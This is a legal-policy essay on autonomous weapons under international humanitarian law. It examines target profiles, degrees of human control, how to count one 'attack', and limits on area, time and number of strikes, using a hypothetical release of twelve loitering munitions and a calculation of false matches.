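# Limiting the scope of a single attack with autonomous weapons, and the human control that remains

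## Autonomous weapons and the rules for an attack

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets in response to sensor data, without further human action. Some autonomous weapons are old and mechanically simple, such as naval mines that explode when a ship passes. Other examples are shipboard guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and loitering munitions (small aircraft with warheads that circle over an area and then dive into their targets) if they find the targets on their own. An autonomous weapon may use artificial intelligence, but it does not have to.

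The definition varies little between institutions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same one in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, as does the US Department of Defense in a 2023 directive. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares these with the similar text now before government experts in Geneva and points out that there is no authoritative account of what "selecting" a target involves.

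Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade and still disagree on whether the weapons need their own binding rules, as the Turkish broadcaster A News reported after a review conference there in November 2026. Meanwhile, older law applies, and its duties concern an "attack" and fall on the people who plan or decide on one. Autonomous weapons make these duties harder to apply, because one human decision can now cover several strikes, spread over hours and many square kilometres, on objects that nobody has looked at.

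### From activation to engagement

Most weapons apply force to a particular place at a particular time. A gun crew, for example, fires at a map reference because someone has judged that the enemy is there. Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons, contrasts this in *Target profiles* (2019) with weapons that apply force to a "what". Unlike a shell, such a weapon needs a description of its target in terms that its sensors can register. This description is the target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that, when matched, makes the weapon treat an object as a target.

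Before launch, a person chooses a profile, or accepts the one that the manufacturer built in, and sets whatever limits the weapon allows on where and how long it searches and, if it carries more than one shot, how many times it may strike. After the person activates the weapon, its sensors collect data and a processor compares the data with the profile. A landmine uses a spring instead of a processor for this comparison. If the data match and the weapon is still within its limits, the weapon applies force. One application of force against one target is an engagement. If nothing matches, the weapon keeps searching until it reaches a limit or runs out of power.

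A profile can use only what the sensor measures. Many landmines respond to weight, some anti-armour munitions to the shape of a heat source, certain torpedoes to sound and certain missile defences to a radar signature. Article 36 uses the landmine as an example because its profile is so simple. An anti-personnel mine's profile may be only "more than 10 kg on the pressure plate". Its designers meant it for soldiers, but a child or a goat can also set it off. With a threshold of 150 kg it becomes an anti-vehicle mine, which most people on foot are too light to trigger, but a tractor can set it off as well as a tank.

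The profile only approximates what the user intends to hit, and the difference matters more the longer the weapon runs and the more objects it meets. Designers can narrow the profile, but the weapon will then miss real targets whose signature is slightly off. Or they can leave it broad and rely on the user to keep other objects out of the area. Article 36 gives the example of a munition that responds to the heat of vehicle engines in general. A commander who wants to use it against armoured vehicles in an area where civilians also drive has to know that civilian cars match the profile too, which tests on armoured vehicles alone would not show.

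Machine learning makes that knowledge harder to get. If software has learned to recognise a vehicle from thousands of images, its developers may be unable to name the features that trigger recognition, and the objects it mistakes for the vehicle may look nothing like it to a human. The ICRC therefore concludes that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to blind firing, and that existing law forbids it.

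Some proposals add a second profile for things that should make the weapon hold fire, such as an ambulance with its emblem. Article 36 objects that the law presumes people and objects to be civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of recognisable protected objects puts the burden on civilians to be recognisable as protected. The objection seems right, but it is a stronger argument against relying on such a list than against having one.

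### What the person knows at activation

When activating the weapon, the commander can know the target profile, the limits, the weapon's test record and any available intelligence about the area, but not which object will trigger a strike, where or when it will happen, or who will be nearby. If several munitions are in the air, the commander also does not know how many strikes there will be.

Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can launch them without knowing exactly where the target is. Palladyne AI's product page *HARPY* advertises this capability for a loitering munition that hunts radars. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists two more attractions: such weapons react faster than people do, and they keep working when the enemy jams communications.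 The report also describes a drawback. A person can decide to use force further in advance than with other weapons, and so relies on assumptions about what the area will look like later. Those assumptions are much larger for two hours of traffic on a road network than for ten seconds of incoming missiles over open sea.

### Approval, supervision and no one able to step in

Militaries can keep a person involved after launch, to different degrees.

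Under approval, a weapon engages a target only if a person authorises it. The Harop, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), has such a mode, in which a remote operator selects the target from what the munition's sensors have detected. In that mode the Harop falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person must act after the munition finds the target and before it strikes. The US directive separately classes as "semi-autonomous" those weapons meant to engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Sari nevertheless lists the Harop alongside automated systems, so classifying a weapon by product name is of little use without specifying its mode of use.

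Under supervision, the weapon engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The standard example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range. The US Navy has had it in service since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. According to Sari, it searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement. The ICRC includes supervised guns of this type among the systems whose users can cancel or suspend an attack. If an operator does nothing because they are distracted, overloaded or unsure, the strike goes ahead, whereas under approval it would not.

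The Harpy, an older IAI munition that searches for enemy radars and homes in on their emissions, leaves no such role. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", with sensor and warhead on one airframe. Humans have no further part in the attack after launch. This is still unusual. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time, that many are fixed in place, and that militaries mostly use them where there are no civilians. Landmines are the main exception, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines because of the harm they have done to civilians.

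The same munition can come with different arrangements for human control. IAI offers its Mini Harpy, a 50 kg munition with a 7 kg warhead, with either "man in the loop" or fully autonomous operation. At the launch, *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* (Janes) quoted the company as saying that operators keep control up to the last moment and can call off the attack at any stage. The ability to call off an attack would fit approval or supervision equally well. An outsider who finds the wreckage cannot tell which arrangement was in use.

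A targeting aid that only proposes targets to a person, before anyone uses force, is not an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC's paper does not cover such tools. Sari explains that lawyers separate the two because a decision-support tool produces assessments and recommendations, while an autonomous weapon applies force itself, so the rules on weapons govern it directly. But the tool raises the same question about checking, because an officer who approves a machine's proposal after a glance at the screen is legally the person who decides, yet may know no more about the target than someone who has just released a Harpy.

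### The rules for an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to international armed conflicts. Several of these rules are also customary law, so they bind states that never joined the treaty. The Protocol's definition of attacks covers defensive as well as offensive violence against an enemy, so a Phalanx shooting down a missile is carrying out an attack in the legal sense. The definition does not settle whether a weapon that strikes five times has carried out one attack or five, and lawyers disagree about it.

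The basic rule of distinction requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

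Those last words matter for a weapon that strikes long after its user has decided to attack. A tank or an air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, meaning that its intrinsic character is military, and it will most likely still be a lawful target in two hours. A civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. The ICRC uses this case to argue that states should confine autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. If there is doubt about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is in military use, the Protocol requires an attacker to presume that it is not.

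The ban on indiscriminate attacks follows from the principle of distinction. It covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks using a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, and attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The Protocol also names specific types of indiscriminate attack, such as bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander activates an autonomous weapon against troop carriers and could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it as well. It takes the same view if the commander activates the weapon without knowing what else might trigger it.

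The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage, taken together, would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". It sets no numerical limit on civilian harm and gives no formula for weighing that harm against military advantage. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so civilian deaths do not by themselves make an attack unlawful, and an attack that was expected to cause excessive harm is unlawful even if it causes little. Attackers using an autonomous weapon do not know where it will explode, so they have to estimate the expected harm and advantage across every place where it could.

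Attackers must take precautions to make the other rules work. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack likely to be disproportionate. Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Someone must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

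Two of these duties are hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Verification seems to require a particular object to verify, but at activation there is only a target profile. Cancellation requires a person who could notice the problem and a communication link through which to act on it. A supervised gun has both, but a fire-and-forget munition has neither, so its users have to fulfill all their duties to civilians before launch.

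### An example: twelve munitions, 100 square kilometres, two hours

A hypothetical case helps quantify these duties. A commander releases 12 loitering munitions, each with one warhead, against mobile air-defence radars. The munitions are allowed to search a 10 km by 10 km area for two hours. The area also contains 60 civilian vehicles and machines with outlines similar to those of the radars, such as mobile cranes or drilling rigs.

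Existing weapons have similar capabilities. IAI gives the Mini Harpy an endurance of at least 80 minutes and a range of 100 km, and the larger Harop can fly for about six hours. The phrase "similar outline" implies that the munitions recognise their target at least partly by its shape. A munition that homes only on radar emissions would not attack a crane, but a radar crew can defeat it temporarily by switching off the transmitter. The Mini Harpy carries both a camera and a radar-homing seeker.

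The intended targets are military objectives by nature, so their legal status should not change within two hours. The other 60 objects make the case difficult. On average there is one for every 1.7 square kilometres. For simplicity their number stays at 60 throughout, although real traffic would come and go.

The commander knows the profile, the boundary of the area, the time limit and the maximum of 12 engagements, but not how many radars are inside the boundary or where they are. Between 0 and 12 strikes may follow, anywhere in the 100 square kilometres and at any time in the 120 minutes, on radars, civilian machines or both. The example does not specify how often the munitions mistake a crane for a radar, or whether anyone watches them after release.

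Does this release count as one attack or twelve, and how large may one attack be? What does control over the attack consist of after the munitions are released? Can people exercise that control over twelve munitions, given two hours and a screen?

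## What counts as one attack

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not specify how many acts make one attack. Both "attacks" and "acts" are plural, so under this wording an attack could be one act of violence or a hundred. The definition contains nothing about duration or distance. The rest of the article covers where the rules apply, for instance in air and naval warfare that may affect civilians on land, and does not define the size of an attack either.

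CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law, describes an "attack" as "combat action". That could mean one sniper's shot. In ordinary speech, it could also mean a company of a hundred soldiers assaulting a hill for most of a morning and firing thousands of shots.

In an assault like that, it rarely matters whether lawyers count one attack or several, because people keep making decisions throughout. A soldier who sees a child in a doorway can hold fire. Sari cites the British military manual, under which responsibility for precautions extends from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The manual's test is whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. After a commander releases twelve fire-and-forget munitions, nobody has any discretion left, so the assessment before launch is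 the only one. The larger the attack, the more that assessment has to cover.

*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), includes a text box on what counts as one attack. The report draws on a November 2022 workshop at which 27 legal experts discussed autonomous weapons. According to the box, the count matters because each new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions. A release that contains twelve attacks therefore needs twelve assessments, while one assessment may be enough for a release that contains a single attack. The experts did not agree on how to count the attacks in a release, and the box does not take a position.

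### Three readings

Some participants at the workshop argued that "every shot is an attack". This rule is clear, but nobody could apply it literally to a Phalanx, which fires up to 75 rounds a second at one incoming missile. In October 2025, the ICRC proposed a more workable version that counts by target. Each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object counts as an attack, whether the weapon uses one strike or several at once.

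The ICRC also holds that such an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, even if the weapon finds its target an hour later. It reasons that the law requires human beings to assess attacks, and no human being takes part in selecting or engaging the target after activation. If the attack began only when the sensor found a match, nobody would be left to assess it. The ICRC finds support in the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when it explodes. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this, so its reading is a proposal rather than settled law.

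A much broader reading treats the activation and everything that follows from it as one attack. It is hard to find a government that explicitly defends this. The United States comes closest in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the government experts in Geneva. The paper starts from the premise that the rules govern attacks, not the firing or activation of weapons as such. One firing may therefore be only part of an attack, and merely activating a weapon might not be an attack at all.

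Taken literally, that rules out equating an activation with an attack. But the paper later discusses weapons that engage targets the commander did not know of at activation. For these, the commander makes one comparison for everything that may follow, weighing the risk to civilians against the military advantage expected from activating the weapon. The United States offers anti-tank mines as a precedent, since the law allows a commander to mine a mountain pass without having a particular tank in mind. On this view, a commander respects distinction by intending to hit potential military objectives and using a weapon that is reliable enough at finding them.

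The American wording makes it harder to say how rules about attacks apply to people, if releasing the munitions is not an attack and no person does anything afterwards. Some duties still apply. The duty of precaution covers those who *plan* an attack, and Bruun and colleagues point out that obligations under the law of armed conflict apply even before an attack begins. The United States also wants commanders to consider warnings, monitoring and self-deactivation when they use such weapons.

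An intermediate reading treats an attack as a bounded tactical action that a person has assessed. It may include several strikes, but there are limits on their number and the period they cover. The British organisation Article 36 gives the main argument for this reading. The law requires people to make a legal judgement about each attack. If an attack can be as large as its planner likes, one judgement can cover any amount of violence, and the requirement becomes meaningless. An attack must therefore have spatial, temporal and conceptual boundaries. Article 36 concludes that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a new human decision, and that its users must not merge several distinct military objectives into one.

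The argument shows that there has to be a boundary, but not where it lies. According to a briefing by the Geneva Academy, a research centre for the law of armed conflict, people should limit every attack in space and time so that they can recognise changing circumstances and adjust their operations before it is too late.

*Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by Article 36, reported that most commentators accept that one attack can include a series of strikes, several targets and several weapons. This counts against the view that every shot is an attack and, to a lesser degree, against the ICRC's counting of attacks by target. It does not support unlimited attacks, because those commentators mostly had in mind operations in which people keep making decisions.

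The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik has also argued for a middle position. Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*, a summary of his work, describes a commander who has launched 13 attacks if one counts shots, but 8 if one counts targets. An attack could also be a burst of fire at a small group, all the shots at targets that share some characteristic, or a whole activation. Counting activations would permit extensive autonomous action after one assessment, whereas counting shots could make autonomous weapons unusable. Kwik wants a balance between protection and military practicality. That is a reasonable aim for a new rule, but an argument about consequences does not establish what Article 49 already means.

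### How many attacks are the twelve munitions?

Suppose the commander in the earlier example releases the 12 munitions over 100 square kilometres for two hours. Two dive together on the same radar, eight others each hit a different object, and the last two find nothing, which makes ten strikes on nine objects.

| Unit | Number of attacks | What proportionality compares |
|---|---|---|
| Every shot | 10 | Harm and advantage of each strike |
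| Each target (ICRC) | 9 | Harm and advantage for each target |
| Each activation | 1 if one command released all the munitions, 12 if each needed its own | All harm and all advantage that follow from the activation |
| Bounded action | 1 if the commander's assessment holds for the whole area and both hours, otherwise more | All harm and all advantage within those bounds |

If each activation counts as one attack, the number of attacks depends on the launch software. Launching the same munitions over the same area is one attack if the commander presses one button, but twelve if the commander presses twelve buttons in ten seconds. It would be strange if the protection of civilians depended on this difference. Counting all the munitions released for a common purpose as one attack could fix this, but it adds a boundary other than activation.

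However one counts the attacks, the same commander decided on everything in the same minute. Under the ICRC's reading, the commander decided on nine attacks without knowing there would be nine. The two munitions that found no target seem not to have been part of any attack, since an attack in this sense requires an engagement. The attacks can therefore be counted only afterwards, but the commander must make the required assessments beforehand. The ICRC deals with this by requiring the commander to make sure that any possible strike would be lawful, wherever in the area and whenever in the two hours it happened.

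Sari (2026) doubts that anyone can complete the assessment before launch. On this view, the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object that the weapon will hit, so nobody can fulfil it until someone or something has identified that object. Nobody can assess proportionality before then either, because the rule concerns harm from attacks on military objectives, and nobody yet knows that the object is one. Sari does not define an attack, but the argument, if it is right, is a problem for both the single-activation reading and the ICRC, because both put all the human assessment before launch.

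The choice of unit can also change the result of the proportionality test. Suppose all nine objects are radars, and intelligence has warned the commander that one crew often parks in the courtyard of an apartment block, where a strike would probably kill ten residents. If each target counts as one attack, the commander has to weigh ten deaths against destroying one radar. If that is excessive, the commander must cut the courtyard out of the search area or not launch. If the whole activation counts as one attack, the commander weighs ten deaths against destroying nine radars. Neither comparison settles the matter by itself, but the second makes the strike much easier to justify. The separate duty to minimise civilian harm would still require the commander to exclude the courtyard if that was feasible.

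Adding up the harm and advantage of all the strikes makes no difference when each carries the same risk, because nine times the harm is then weighed against nine times the advantage. It matters when a few strikes are much worse than the others, as some will be in an area of 100 square kilometres with a town in it.

Suppose the commander expects one of the nine objects to be a drilling rig, mistaken for a radar, with a driver inside. If each target counts as a separate attack, the strike on the rig is an attack on a civilian object, with no military advantage to weigh against the driver's death. But if all the strikes that follow one activation count as a single attack, the driver's death is a small part of the harm from a mostly successful attack on radars. Counting by activation thus turns a problem of distinction into one of proportionality, where the advantage of destroying the radars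 can outweigh the driver's death. The American approach partly guards against this by requiring reliability, but the paper gives no error rate at which a weapon stops being reliable enough.

### Separate targets and combined advantage

Two legal texts bear on how much a commander may lump together, and they seem to pull in opposite directions.

Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol forbids a bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives as a single one, if they lie in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. Its background is the area bombing of the Second World War, when air forces treated a whole city as the target because it had factories and railway yards. Twelve radars spread evenly over 100 square kilometres would be nearly three kilometres apart, which is surely "clearly separated". But using the twelve munitions bears little resemblance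 to area bombing, because each dives on one object and does not bomb the streets in between. The commander treats the radars as one only in the assessment, and it is doubtful whether that alone amounts to the kind of bombardment the article describes.

So the article probably does not forbid the release, even if part of the area is a town. It does support the narrower point that a commander may not treat distinct targets as one just by giving them a common name, such as "the air-defence network". Article 36's warning against merging distinct objectives is nearly the same, but it is not restricted to populated areas.

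A related dispute concerns the general ban on attacks not directed at "a specific military objective". Bruun and colleagues report that some lawyers think a class of targets can be specific enough, such as "mobile air-defence radars in this area", while others insist that an autonomous weapon must be directed at one particular target. On the stricter view, the commander could not release the munitions without knowing which radar each would hit, and they would then hardly be autonomous weapons. A similar question has come up in Geneva, where the deciding test in the draft text of June 2026 is whether people have determined the "specific target or group of targets".

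The other text is a set of declarations. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the military advantage anticipated from an attack means the advantage from the attack "considered as a whole", not only from "isolated or particular parts" of it. Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Spain have made similar declarations. There is a good military reason for this, since an air strike meant to draw the enemy away from a landing elsewhere may achieve almost nothing where the bombs fall. Similarly, if aircraft can pass only after all nine radars are gone, destroying the ninth brings far more than one ninth of the advantage.

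These states evidently think that an attack can have parts, which is difficult to reconcile with "every shot is an attack". It also fits poorly with the ICRC's count by target, although one could count by target for distinction and still consider what each strike contributes to a larger plan. But the declarations do not help to decide how large an attack may be. Applying them requires a commander to consider the whole attack, and so to know already where it begins and ends, which makes it circular to cite them as evidence that a long operation is one attack.

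They also concern only the advantage. A commander who adds up the advantage over the whole attack must also add up the civilian harm over the same attack. Suppose that nine strikes would together open an air corridor, and that each would kill three civilians. Comparing three deaths with the corridor for each strike would count the same corridor nine times. The commander should instead compare all 27 deaths with the one corridor.

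Read this way, the two texts are compatible. One attack may have several objectives and a combined advantage, as long as the attacker aims at and assesses each objective separately. This fits the bounded-action reading better than the other two readings.

### Two weeks and a whole province

If the search area grew to a province of 10,000 square kilometres and the time limit to 14 days, the commander would still make one decision, on the first morning. A Harop can fly for about six hours, so automated launchers would have to replace munitions as they ran out. Keeping 12 in the air for the full 14 days would take at least 672. If civilian machines that resemble radars were as common as before, the province would contain 6,000 of them.

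Attacks can still be counted by target. There may be up to 672, and each has to be lawful. But the timing becomes very odd. Since every attack begins at activation, a strike on the thirteenth day belongs to an attack that has supposedly been going on for almost two weeks, against an object that may not have been in the province when the attack began. The duty to cancel or suspend the attack would presumably last just as long, even for munitions that nobody can recall.

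The ICRC would not accept such a release. Users must account for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, which the ICRC considers possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. Nobody can do this across a province for two weeks. Rejecting the release seems right, but the way attacks are counted has little to do with it. The requirement to foresee the circumstances of every strike rules out the release, and would do so even if the whole operation were one attack.

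The single-activation reading fares much worse because it treats the whole two weeks as one attack. Proportionality then compares all the civilian harm in the province over that time with the destruction of its air defences. The Protocol's rules are supposed to work on a smaller scale, although military planners do assess campaigns this way. A strike on the ninth day that kills a family to destroy one broken-down radar is never assessed on its own. The same reasoning would also cover an activation lasting two years. This is the open-ended decision that Article 36 wants to exclude, and its objection seems decisive against a reading with no limit other than the activation.

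Appeals judges rejected a similar shortcut in 2009, in the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. His defence tried to establish that attacks were lawful from the character of the zones where they took place. Sari recounts that the judges rejected this and required the distinction between civilian and military to be made case by case, in specific incidents. The judges were not deciding how large an attack may be, and people, not autonomous weapons, had chosen the targets. Still, if the character of a zone could not justify the shelling of Sarajevo, a commander can hardly justify each strike in a province by pointing out that the province is full of air defences.

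On the bounded-action reading, the two weeks cannot be one attack, because no assessment from the first morning would still be valid on the ninth day. Article 36 quotes a 2019 ICRC statement that the assumptions behind an attack must remain valid until it is carried out. The operation would have to be split into separate attacks, with a new human decision before each. If one decision can cover 100 square kilometres for two hours, as in the original example, covering the province for two weeks would take 16,800 decisions. If the information stays valid for six hours, it would take 5,600. An army might well find either number unacceptable, which partly explains the appeal of a broader definition of one attack.

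But the reading gives no basis for choosing between two hours and six. Boulanin and colleagues listed this among the open questions in 2021, asking how far in advance and from how far away the required evaluations may be made. Article 36 accepts that the right area and duration will differ with the weapon and the place, and concedes that a numerical cap on strikes per attack would perhaps inevitably be arbitrary. The reading is also circular, because a person must assess each attack, and an attack is whatever a person has been able to assess. A confident commander can therefore have a larger attack than a cautious one. To prevent this, the limits on area, time and strikes have to be based on something other than the commander's confidence.

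## Limits on targets, area, time and number of strikes

One basis for setting limits on an autonomous weapon is the mistakes it could make within them. A commander can estimate how many civilian objects resemble the target, how often the weapon will examine each one and how many strikes it can carry out, then tighten a limit if these estimates suggest too many mistakes. Limits can apply to the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. They can also restrict the situations in which the weapon may be used, for example to places without civilians.

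The ICRC (2021) recommended all five limits to governments. It based them largely on existing practice, in which most autonomous weapons run in autonomous mode only for short periods. Each limit reduces a different uncertainty and can fail in a different way.

### Types of target

A limit on targets reduces uncertainty about what the weapon will hit, and about whether that object will still be a lawful target when the weapon strikes. Engineers build the limit into the target profile. If a weapon comes with several profiles, a commander can also order that only some be available.

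The ICRC wants to limit targets to military objectives by nature because their status is stable, unlike that of a lorry borrowed to carry troops, and because they tend to look different from civilian objects. A weapon that responds to the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, as the ICRC points out, whereas one that targets utility trucks used by soldiers may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The second reason is weaker for the twelve munitions in the earlier example, because cranes and drilling rigs resemble the radars. Even if the rules allowed attacks only on radars, the cranes would still match the target profile.

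Even a simple profile can match things its designers meant to exclude. Article 36 cites 2001 research by sports scientists at Loughborough University, who found that a skipping child can easily exceed the 150 kg threshold of an anti-vehicle mine.

### Area

Limiting the area reduces uncertainty about where the strikes will fall, and therefore about which people and objects the weapon may encounter. Some weapons have this limit because they cannot move. In others, software compares the weapon's position with a boundary the user has entered. Article 36 notes that this area can be much smaller than the weapon's range, because the user can set the weapon to search for targets only during part of its flight. A munition might fly 80 km with its targeting switched off and then search an area of a few square kilometres.

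The boundary is only as accurate as the weapon's estimate of its own position. Suppose an enemy transmits false satellite signals that put the munitions 500 m east of their calculated position. The 10 km by 10 km search box then also moves 500 m east, and the munitions search five square kilometres that nobody has assessed, which could be the edge of a town. The commander can guard against this by setting the boundary 500 m inside the assessed area on every side. That reduces the search area from 100 to 81 square kilometres, and it helps only if the error is no larger than expected. The ICRC gives such deception as one reason autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

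### Duration

A time limit reduces uncertainty about what will change between the commander's assessment and the last strike. A timer or the weapon's fuel supply can set the limit. For weapons that nobody can switch off remotely, the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, calls for two mechanisms. The first destroys or neutralises the weapon. The second is a backup that relies on a component that inevitably runs out, such as a battery, so the weapon stops working even if the first mechanism fails.

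A time limit does not adjust to events on the ground. If a column of refugees enters the area after 20 minutes, a two-hour limit leaves the munitions active for another 100. A car at 50 km/h crosses the 10 km box in 12 minutes, so the traffic inside could be replaced ten times before the limit expires. The ICRC wants the backup to disable the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose, but a battery running out can only approximate that moment.

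Time limits also usually start too late, because they run from activation, when the information behind the decision may already be old. Article 36 therefore proposes a separate rule that the human judgement must come close enough in time to the weapon's search to be relevant. If the commander relies on photographs taken three hours before launch, they are five hours old when the weapon strikes at the end of a two-hour search.

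### Number of strikes

Limiting the number of engagements reduces uncertainty about the total harm. The simplest way to do this is to load or launch fewer munitions. Article 36 also calls for users to control the scale of each strike, because a commander needs to know much more about the surroundings to use a warhead that throws fragments over a wide area than to use a single bullet.

A cap on the number of strikes is hard to enforce across a group of weapons. If a commander releases twelve munitions but wants only three strikes, the munitions need a radio link to keep a common count. If the enemy jams the link, the munitions either keep attacking and the cap fails, or they hold fire and the enemy can easily disarm them by jamming. Launching only three munitions avoids the problem, but three search more slowly than twelve.

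Strikes on wrong targets also count toward a cap, and each new launch resets it. Four launches with a cap of three each still allow twelve strikes, but the commander can check what the first three hit before launching more.

### Absence of civilians

The fifth limit reduces the number of people and objects that the weapon could harm by mistake or because they are near a target. For example, a target profile that matches civilian cars does little damage in an area without any. Commanders mostly impose this limit through orders and preparation. The ICRC mentions using the weapons on the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing areas, fencing off a military compound, or declaring an air exclusion zone.

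Fences fall down, and the soldiers guarding them may have to flee while the weapon is still active. Article 36 draws this lesson from minefields and adds that such measures tend to shift the burden onto civilians, who have to stay away. People who stay in the area after a warning keep their civilian status.

The ICRC's wording of this limit has varied. In 2021, and again in its 2025 position paper, it referred to situations where civilians and civilian objects "are not present". In 2024 it suggested treaty language about avoiding "concentrations" of them. The area in the example, with 60 civilian machines spread over 100 square kilometres, clearly fails the first test but might pass the second. The difference is large on land, because few places that an army wants to attack have no civilian vehicles.

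### How many cranes would the munitions mistake for radars?

The following calculation shows how the limits interact. All its inputs are invented, unless otherwise stated.

Suppose there are n civilian machines in the area, the munitions look at each of them k times, and each look has a chance p of producing a false match. If the looks are independent, the chance that a particular machine never produces a false match is (1−p)^k. The chance that it produces at least one is therefore 1−(1−p)^k, and the expected number of machines wrongly matched is

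n(1−(1−p)^k).

With n = 60, k = 4 and p = 0.01, the expected number of matches is about 2.4. Each match leads to a strike as long as there are munitions left. When p is small, the expected number is close to the total number of looks multiplied by p. Halving both n and k therefore reduces it to about 0.6, because the number of looks falls from 240 to 60.

Halving both the area and the time is not enough to achieve this, because if the same twelve munitions search half the area at the same pace, they pass over each remaining machine twice as often. The table assumes that the machines are evenly spread and stay where they are.

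| Area | Time | n | k | Expected number wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 2 hours | 60 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 50 km² | 2 hours | 30 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 100 km² | 1 hour | 60 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 50 km² | 1 hour | 30 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 50 km² | 30 minutes | 30 | 2 | 0.6 |

A smaller area by itself barely reduces the expected number of mistakes. It is still useful, because a commander can find out more about 50 square kilometres than about 100, and can choose the half with fewer cranes. In this calculation, most of the reduction comes from the time limit. The time limit also makes the attack less effective, because the munitions get fewer looks at the radars. If they recognise a real radar half the time they look at it, they find 94% of the radars in the area with four looks at each and 75% with two.

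If the munitions are expected to match 0.6 civilian machines on average, there is a 45% chance that they will match at least one. That risk is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's demand that the commander make sure every possible strike would be lawful.

The result is very sensitive to p. Article 36 quotes a 2003 Russian paper's claim that the fuses of modern mines can classify an object with a probability above 0.95. If the other 5% were all false matches, the original release would wrongly match about 11 machines, nearly one for each munition.

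A cap of three engagements reduces the maximum number of wrong strikes from twelve to three. It does not make the munitions any better at recognising radars, and with p at 0.01 it lowers the expected number of wrong strikes only from 2.4 to about 2.0, or somewhat less if radars use up some of the three engagements.

### When the mistakes are not independent

The formula treats each look as independent of the others, which is doubtful for munitions that all run the same software. If the software mistakes a certain drilling rig for a radar, it will probably do so again on the next pass, and with every other rig of the same model.

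Suppose the 1% comes from a test on 100 models of civilian machine, in which the software mistook one model for a target every time and never mistook the other 99. The munitions would then make no mistakes in most areas. But if a construction company has brought 20 rigs of the one misidentified model into the area, all 20 match at the first look, and all twelve munitions may dive on rigs, although the commander expected 2.4 false matches.

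The independence assumption overestimates the average number of false matches. If the 60 machines are a random mix of the 100 models, the expected number is 0.6, because looking at the same machine again gives the same result. But the assumption hides how the mistakes cluster, with none in most places and a great many in a few.

Limits on time and area do little about such a cluster. A shorter search does not help, because a munition needs only one look to select a rig, and half the area may still contain ten of the rigs. The cap is the main limit on the damage, since it stops the munitions after three strikes, but it works only if somebody checks what they hit before launching more.

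Real software probably falls between the two cases. A commander who knows only that the error rate in tests was 1% cannot tell which case the software is closer to, and that uncertainty seems to be the best argument for a cap even when the expected number of mistakes is small.

### Why make the limits binding?

Armed forces could adopt all these limits voluntarily, and to some extent they have. Until 2021 the ICRC left open whether the limits should be law, policy or shared practice. It then supported a treaty, because it expected armed forces to loosen the limits in practice. Many remote-controlled weapons can already identify and track targets on their own, so a software upgrade or even a change of doctrine would be enough for them to fire on their own too.

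The ICRC also argues that a treaty could settle states' differing readings of the existing law, and that bans work best before armies have the weapon. It points to blinding lasers, which states banned before anyone had fielded them, and contrasts them with anti-personnel mines, which some military powers are reluctant to give up before their potential adversaries do.

The appeal to existing practice is in some tension with the call for a treaty. If armies already keep to the limits for their own reasons, they could easily accept a treaty, but it would change little. The case for a treaty therefore depends on the forecast that practice will change. The ICRC says this has begun, with looser constraints on where armies use such weapons and against which targets.

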